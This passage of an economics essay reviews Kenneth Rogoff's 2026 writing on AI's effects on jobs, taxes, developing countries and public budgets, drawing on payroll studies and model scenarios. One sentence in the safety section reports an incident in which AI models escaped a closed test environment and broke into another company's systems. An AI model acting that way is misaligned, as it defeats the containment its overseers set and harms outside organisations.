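Rogoff's remark about younger workers has better support than his figure for displaced workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in a typical month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up or take over, then compared employment in these groups since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

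Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If both sets of groups had started with 100 jobs, the most exposed would have ended up with 89, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 in the others. This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

This gap arose mostly because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. Employment is flat or rising where they use it more as an assistant. Base pay has changed little.

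One possible explanation is that language models are good at what people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and worse at what they learn through years of practice. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, puts more weight on the tasks a job involves. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he estimates that AI could easily do 95 percent of the work, mostly analysis and writing, that he did as a junior staff member at the council in the 1990s. It couldn't do his later job as chair, which consisted largely of meetings, briefings and testimony. Both jobs involve a computer, so Rogoff's phrase "anyone who works with a computer" is too broad.

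Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they adjust for the education that occupations require, and some of it appeared before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. But it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody knows how large a part.

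For workers of all ages combined, the same records show no widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Growth in highly exposed occupations has almost stopped, however. In *Canaries Dashboard*, Richardson reports that employment in them was only 0.1 percent higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 1.1 percent in the least exposed. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, found no material rise in US unemployment from AI, despite Amodei's warnings.

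Some evidence also supports the argument that Rogoff granted in April. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026) shows young home health aides gaining jobs faster than older ones. Machines can't yet do that work, but it pays badly, so it is a poor example of work for which people are "very well compensated".

Unlike a factory worker laid off at fifty, a graduate who never gets a first office job has not lost a salary or seen a workplace close. The graduate may also take other work and never appear in the unemployment figures. This may still cause political anger, but Rogoff's comparison with manufacturing does not show what form it would take.

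### Three scenarios for 2030

Brynjolfsson expects US unemployment in 2030 to be "somewhere in its historical range", a forecast that is easy to meet because the range includes the pandemic peak. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, calculated what would happen under three sets of assumptions but did not assign probabilities to them.

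In their model, each task goes to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. AI directly affects only cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs and employ 62 percent of US workers. People who lose these jobs need time to find new ones, often in a different kind of work.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks performed with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
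| Part of this that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
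| Other pay, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Only the extreme scenario resembles Rogoff's October column. The United States has roughly 100 million cognitive workers, so in that scenario it would lose a little over 20 million of these jobs. For losses to reach hundreds of millions by 2030, much of the world would have to lose jobs on a similar scale.

The extreme scenario also combines the two sides of the April column. Pay for work that AI can't do rises by a third, but almost one in five cognitive workers is unemployed because they can't move into that work fast enough. If pay adjusted at once, unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6 percent, but their pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI.

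The model probably overstates the earnings of people who change occupations, since they immediately receive the full wage in their new one. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could hold down pay for physical work.

The quiet labor market of 2026 does not rule out the extreme scenario, because all three scenarios start from the same conditions in mid-2026 and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. A survey of 10,980 US adults suggests that the public expects something close to the substantial scenario.

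Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) points out that growth as fast as in the extreme scenario could bring in a lot of extra tax revenue to support displaced workers. As a rough estimate using the tax rates from the earlier example, if output without AI is 100, the government collects 24 without AI and about 29 in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues estimate that replacing the lost income of cognitive workers would take about 9 percent of GDP, or 12 in these units. The extra revenue of 5 would cover less than half of that. A capital tax of about 25 percent would cover all of it, if investment did not fall in response. That is below the 30 percent rate on wages, so the difficulty would be mainly the political one that Rogoff described.

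AI that raises GDP less could strain the budget more. Korinek and colleagues also consider a case in which AI replaces many workers but raises GDP by only 7.2 percent, partly because the economy is slow to add capital. Total labor income then falls, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the GDP gain. At the example's tax rates, revenue would rise from 24 to only about 24.4, while the compensation would cost about 6.

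## Mid-2026: countries left out, and taxes for a world with less paid work

Extra tax revenue from AI can support displaced workers only if their own government collects it. Rogoff took up this problem in a June 2026 column, *Who are the likely winners and losers in the AI race?* (2026), which The Guardian ran under the title *Will the AI economy create a permanent underclass?*

Rogoff wrote the column from San Francisco, where firms were offering top programmers hundreds of millions of dollars to switch employers. Engineers at less successful start-ups feared that AI would take over coding before they got rich, and that they would fall into "the ranks of the permanent poor". The conventional wisdom there was that they had five to ten years before they would need a generous universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work. Rogoff reported these views without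 endorsing them, and noted that economists still disagree about whether AI will destroy jobs or create them.

Rogoff complained that the engineers were worrying about the wrong people, because most of those left behind would live outside the United States and outside countries such as South Korea, Japan and Taiwan that supply the AI industry. Their governments would have no windfall profits to redistribute and no surge in tax revenue, so they might have no way to cushion mass job losses.

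Other economists had raised this worry before ChatGPT. Naked Capitalism's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity* (2021) summarizes a working paper that challenges the assumption that new technology will keep raising living standards in developing countries.

How much a country loses depends on who employs the displaced workers. Suppose a bank in Nairobi replaces clerks whose wages total $1 million a year with Californian software that costs $300,000. The bank gains $700,000, which Kenya can tax. At the rates in the earlier revenue example, 30 percent on wages and 15 percent on profits, Kenya's tax revenue falls from $300,000 to $105,000. If the clerks work in Bangalore for an American bank, the whole saving goes to the United States and India loses all the tax. Rogoff's warning therefore applies most to countries that export office work.

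A poor country could hardly afford a basic income even without AI. If it produces $2,000 per person a year and collects 15 percent of that in taxes, it has $300 per person for everything the government does. A basic income of just a dollar a day would cost $365 per person a year.

### Electricity, savings and minerals

Rogoff asked how African firms could compete when hundreds of millions of people on the continent have no electricity. That is a serious obstacle to building an AI industry, but it also limits how many jobs AI can take. A language model does not replace a farmer or a market trader, and a far smaller share of workers have office jobs in poor countries than in the United States. For most people in poor countries, the bigger danger is that the factories and phone centers that might have hired them never open, as Rogoff described in 2017.

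He saw a shortage of capital for data centers in Latin America, where savings rates are low and repeated debt crises have made foreign investors wary. Borrowing $10 billion for a project at 10 percent instead of 5 percent adds $500 million a year in interest. A foreign company could build a data center with its own money, but most of the profit would leave the country.

Some countries in both regions have minerals that the AI industry needs, including copper, lithium, cobalt and rare earths. Rogoff named Chile, Peru and Mexico as likely winners, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo if its civil war ever subsides. Mines are easier to tax than software companies because the owners cannot move the ore. But mineral wealth has often been a curse, as Rogoff pointed out, and a government can collect a lot of money without having the institutions to spread it across society.

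He was not much more confident about the two countries leading in AI, China and the United States. China could win the AI race and still struggle to keep society stable unless it expanded its safety net. The United States was more dynamic but "hardly better prepared" for the effect on workers, and would have to spread the gains beyond a few early movers and technology billionaires. Because both countries have AI profits to tax, their difficulty is political.

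Rogoff ended with the prospect of billions of people in developing countries falling ever further behind. They could fall behind while still getting richer. If income per head grows by 5 percent a year in a rich country and 2 percent in a poor one, a gap of ten to one becomes about eighteen to one after twenty years, yet people in the poor country are almost 50 percent better off. Rogoff did not distinguish this outcome from the much worse one in which AI destroys jobs and incomes fall.

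### India's IT firms are still hiring

Rogoff's most testable claim is one he repeated from April, that India's outsourcing industry could be among the hardest hit by AI. He wrote that AI was devouring mid-level office workers "like plankton".

The industry's largest employers have not shrunk so far. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reports this increase for the five biggest IT services firms from April to September 2026. They added only 3,097 people in the same months of 2025, mainly because Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest, was laying off nearly 20,000. An analyst quoted in the article estimates a smaller increase for 2026, of 11,000 to 12,000.

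Either number is small for firms of this size. TCS had 598,056 employees at the end of September (Dhruvaraj, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*, 2026). Infosys had 332,542, just 551 more than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%*, 2026). HCLTech had a record 230,339, up 1.6 percent over the year (IANS, *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters*, 2026). These three firms alone employ about 1.16 million people, so 16,055 new jobs across all five amount to growth of less than 1.4 percent in six months.

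The mix of workers in these jobs is also changing, which the totals don't show. New graduates account for 60 to 65 percent of the net increase. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that layoffs exceed replacement hiring particularly among people with five to twelve years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. AI is reducing the routine work in these roles. In the American payroll records, only the youngest workers lost ground. The Indian pattern fits Rogoff's phrase about mid-level workers better, though it rests on one executive's account.

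Sharma also said that hiring for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialized engineering was growing by about 16 percent a year, while IT hiring overall had fallen by 3 percent. People who lose the older jobs may not have the skills for the new ones, which is the problem of adaptation that Rogoff raised in April.

AI can hurt these firms before it reduces their staff. If ten programmers with AI can do what twelve did before, a client will want to pay for ten. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) lists such pressure on prices, economic uncertainty and geopolitical volatility among the reasons for weak demand. The headcounts don't show how much each of these contributed, and they include staff outside India.

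Rogoff also allowed for a better outcome. He thought India had enough technical talent to become one of the main winners, but many of its best people move to California. Donald Trump's immigration restrictions might keep more of them at home, and Rogoff left open whether that would help India.

### Europe and shorter hours

Europe has few AI companies too, and in *Thriving in Today's Age of Abundance* (2026), Rogoff expected the European Union to be one of the biggest losers from AI. Energy is expensive there, capital markets are fragmented, and high taxes make it hard to keep the best researchers. A major crisis of Europe's aging welfare states seemed inevitable to him. But he thought Europeans were better prepared than Americans or Asians for a world in which machines produce plenty and people work less.

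Europeans take longer vacations, work fewer hours and care less about their careers, which Rogoff attributed partly to generous welfare states and to taxes that make unpaid activities more attractive. They also have a long-standing consensus in favor of redistribution. If AI greatly reduces labor's share of income, he reasoned, societies used to redistribution may adapt more easily than those in which work is the main source of income.

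This brings him closer to Leontief's proposal of shorter hours. If demand for labor falls by a fifth, a firm with 100 employees on 40 hours a week can dismiss 20 of them, or keep all 100 on 32 hours. Cutting hours spreads the loss, but everyone's weekly pay falls by a fifth unless hourly pay rises or the government makes up the difference. It also works only where employees can do one another's jobs. If a company no longer needs translators, cutting its electricians' hours doesn't help, because the translators can't do the electricians' work.

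Europeans' taste for leisure does little to prepare them for unemployment, because someone on a six-week vacation still has a job to return to. Rogoff himself feared that people with more free time and fewer economic outlets would become more resentful of immigrants, which suggests that society would not be at ease with having less work. The argument of his June column also applies to Europe, whose habit of sharing is less useful if the profits are in California. He conceded that Europe "must first find a way to get there".

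### How a VAT reaches existing wealth

The column's most concrete proposal concerns value-added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption that firms collect at each stage of production and the final buyer pays. At a rate of 20 percent, a sawmill that sells a carpenter wood for 400 euros adds 80 in tax, which it sends to the government. The carpenter sells a table for 1,000 euros plus 200 in tax, subtracts the 80 paid to the sawmill, and sends the government the remaining 120. The government receives 200 euros in all, the same amount the table's buyer paid in tax.

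Buyers pay the same value-added tax (VAT) whether their money comes from wages, dividends or transfers. Rogoff therefore thought Europe's VAT looked increasingly suited to a "post-work economy", or at least to one that taxes consumption more heavily than labor income. When income moves from workers to owners, a tax on wages brings in less, but VAT revenue holds up as long as the owners spend as much of the money as the workers did.

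He also argued that VAT achieves many of the aims of a wealth tax because it reduces what capital can buy, and that it meets less political resistance. If a country introduces a 20 percent VAT and prices rise by the full amount, someone with 1,000 in savings can buy only goods that used to cost 833. The other 167, which is 20 percent of 833, goes to the government. The government has in effect taken a sixth of the savings, though the owner pays only when spending them. European countries already have VAT, so they would have to raise the rate to reduce the value of existing wealth any further.

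VAT reduces the value of wages in the same way. A worker who earns 1,000 can buy only 833 worth of goods, so the tax doesn't help workers unless the government cuts their other taxes or gives them the revenue.

Rogoff argues that VAT does less economic harm than an income tax, partly because it doesn't reduce the reward for saving. At 5 percent interest, 1,000 grows to 1,050 in a year. With VAT at 20 percent, the saver can buy goods worth 833 before tax now or 875 next year, which is still 5 percent more. A 20 percent income tax on the interest would cut that reward to 4 percent.

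### Giving the revenue back

VAT is regressive. It takes a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's, because poor households spend nearly everything they earn. Rogoff considered this much less worrying if the revenue pays for large transfers to low- and middle-income households. Even equal payments to everyone reverse the effect, as an invented example with two households and a 10 percent VAT shows.

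| | Poorer household | Richer household |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 22,000 | 400,000 |
| Spending before tax | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| VAT at 10% | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| VAT as a share of income | 9% | 5% |
| Equal transfer | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Net gain or loss | +9,000 | −9,000 |

The transfer is so large because half the households are rich. With nine poorer households for every richer one, each household would get 3,800, and the poorer ones would gain a net 1,800.

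This is close to the consumption tax with a deductible that Rogoff proposed in 2014. At a 20 percent rate, a $50,000 deductible saves $10,000 for a household that spends more than $50,000, the same as a $10,000 payment would. The payment does more for the poorest. A household that spends $20,000 owes nothing under the deductible, but it comes out $6,000 ahead with the VAT and the payment.

The VAT rate would have to be high if AI displaced many workers. If household spending before tax is 60 percent of GDP and VAT covers all of it, raising the 9 percent of GDP needed in the extreme scenario for 2030 would require a 15 percent rate on top of existing taxes. Exemptions would push the rate higher. Governments also couldn't use the same revenue to reduce the deficits that worried Rogoff in April.

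### Wealth that nobody spends

The main objection to relying on VAT is that the very rich spend only a small part of what they own. Someone with a fortune of 1 billion who spends 12 million a year, including VAT at 20 percent, pays 2 million in VAT, or 0.2 percent of the fortune. A 2 percent wealth tax would take 20 million if the government could enforce it, which Rogoff doubted in 2014.

Defenders of consumption taxes can answer that the owner only postpones the tax. If 1,000 earns 5 percent a year for twenty years, it grows to 2,653, and spending it then yields 442 in VAT. That is what the original 167 would have grown to at the same interest rate. But this holds only if someone eventually spends the money in a country that charges the tax. Displaced workers need support in the meantime, and heavily indebted governments are badly placed to borrow against VAT that a billionaire's grandchildren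 may one day pay. An unspent fortune also gives its owner political influence.

Anton Korinek, one of the economists behind the scenarios for 2030, and Lee Lockwood partly support Rogoff in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They find that consumption taxes could become a main source of revenue as AI displaces labor. But if autonomous AI systems later produce most of the output and also absorb a growing share of it, human consumption would become too small a tax base, and governments would need to tax the AI systems themselves. Chips and power plants that firms buy to run more AI, for example, would be output that households don't consume. Rogoff's VAT therefore suits a period in which people have less work but still consume most of what the economy produces.

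One attraction of VAT for the countries in the June column is that governments charge it where the customer lives. Kenya can tax a Californian company's subscription sold in Nairobi even though the company earns its profits elsewhere. But Kenyan customers would probably bear most of the cost, so the tax would bring in little from California, although it can move money from richer Kenyans to poorer ones.

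### Safety first, and a warning in Seoul

In August 2026 Rogoff wrote that AI raises profound concerns about employment, inequality and social cohesion, but that "none is more important than safety". The column, *Kenneth Rogoff warns that the quest for AI dominance is driving governments*, followed an incident in which AI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into another company's systems. He argued that governments can correct rules that prove too strict, but the damage from rushing ahead may be permanent. He saw little lasting advantage in racing, because China keeps catching up with American breakthroughs, and called for international cooperation similar to nuclear arms control.

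Slower development would also give workers more time to adapt. But safety rules would not necessarily slow job losses, because an AI system that never breaks out of its test environment can still do an accountant's work.

Rogoff returned to public budgets on November 12, in a panel discussion at the Bank of Korea in Seoul. South Korea was among the winners in his June column, and he told his hosts that they were "almost like a suburb of Silicon Valley" (Im, 2026, *Korea's AI windfall comes with risks*). But he was sure that the AI bubble would burst and hurt Korea badly. He did not know when, and he added that prices might triple again first (김, 2026, *AI 거품 꺼지면 한국 고통스러울 것…언제일진 몰라*). He advised the government against raising spending whenever revenue improved, because countries with fairly low public debt cope better with such shocks. The same advice applies to a basic income, because people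 would count on the payment every year, while the AI profits funding it could vanish in a crash.

Rogoff expected the greatest pressure on budgets, in Korea and elsewhere, to come from dividing money between the old and the young. Older people own much of the wealth and housing, and AI threatens their livelihoods less than those of the young. The American payroll records support the point about livelihoods, but the pattern at India's IT firms does not.

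Rogoff also rejected Elon Musk's view that AI will bring such abundance that nobody need worry about inflation. He said real estate would not become abundant and AI would make minerals more expensive. This complicates his own hopes for an age of abundance, because if housing stays scarce, tenants may have to hand part of any transfer to their landlords in higher rent. A higher VAT would in effect tax retirees' savings as they spend them, but much of the older generation's wealth is in their homes, and VAT does not normally apply to the benefit of living in a home one already owns.
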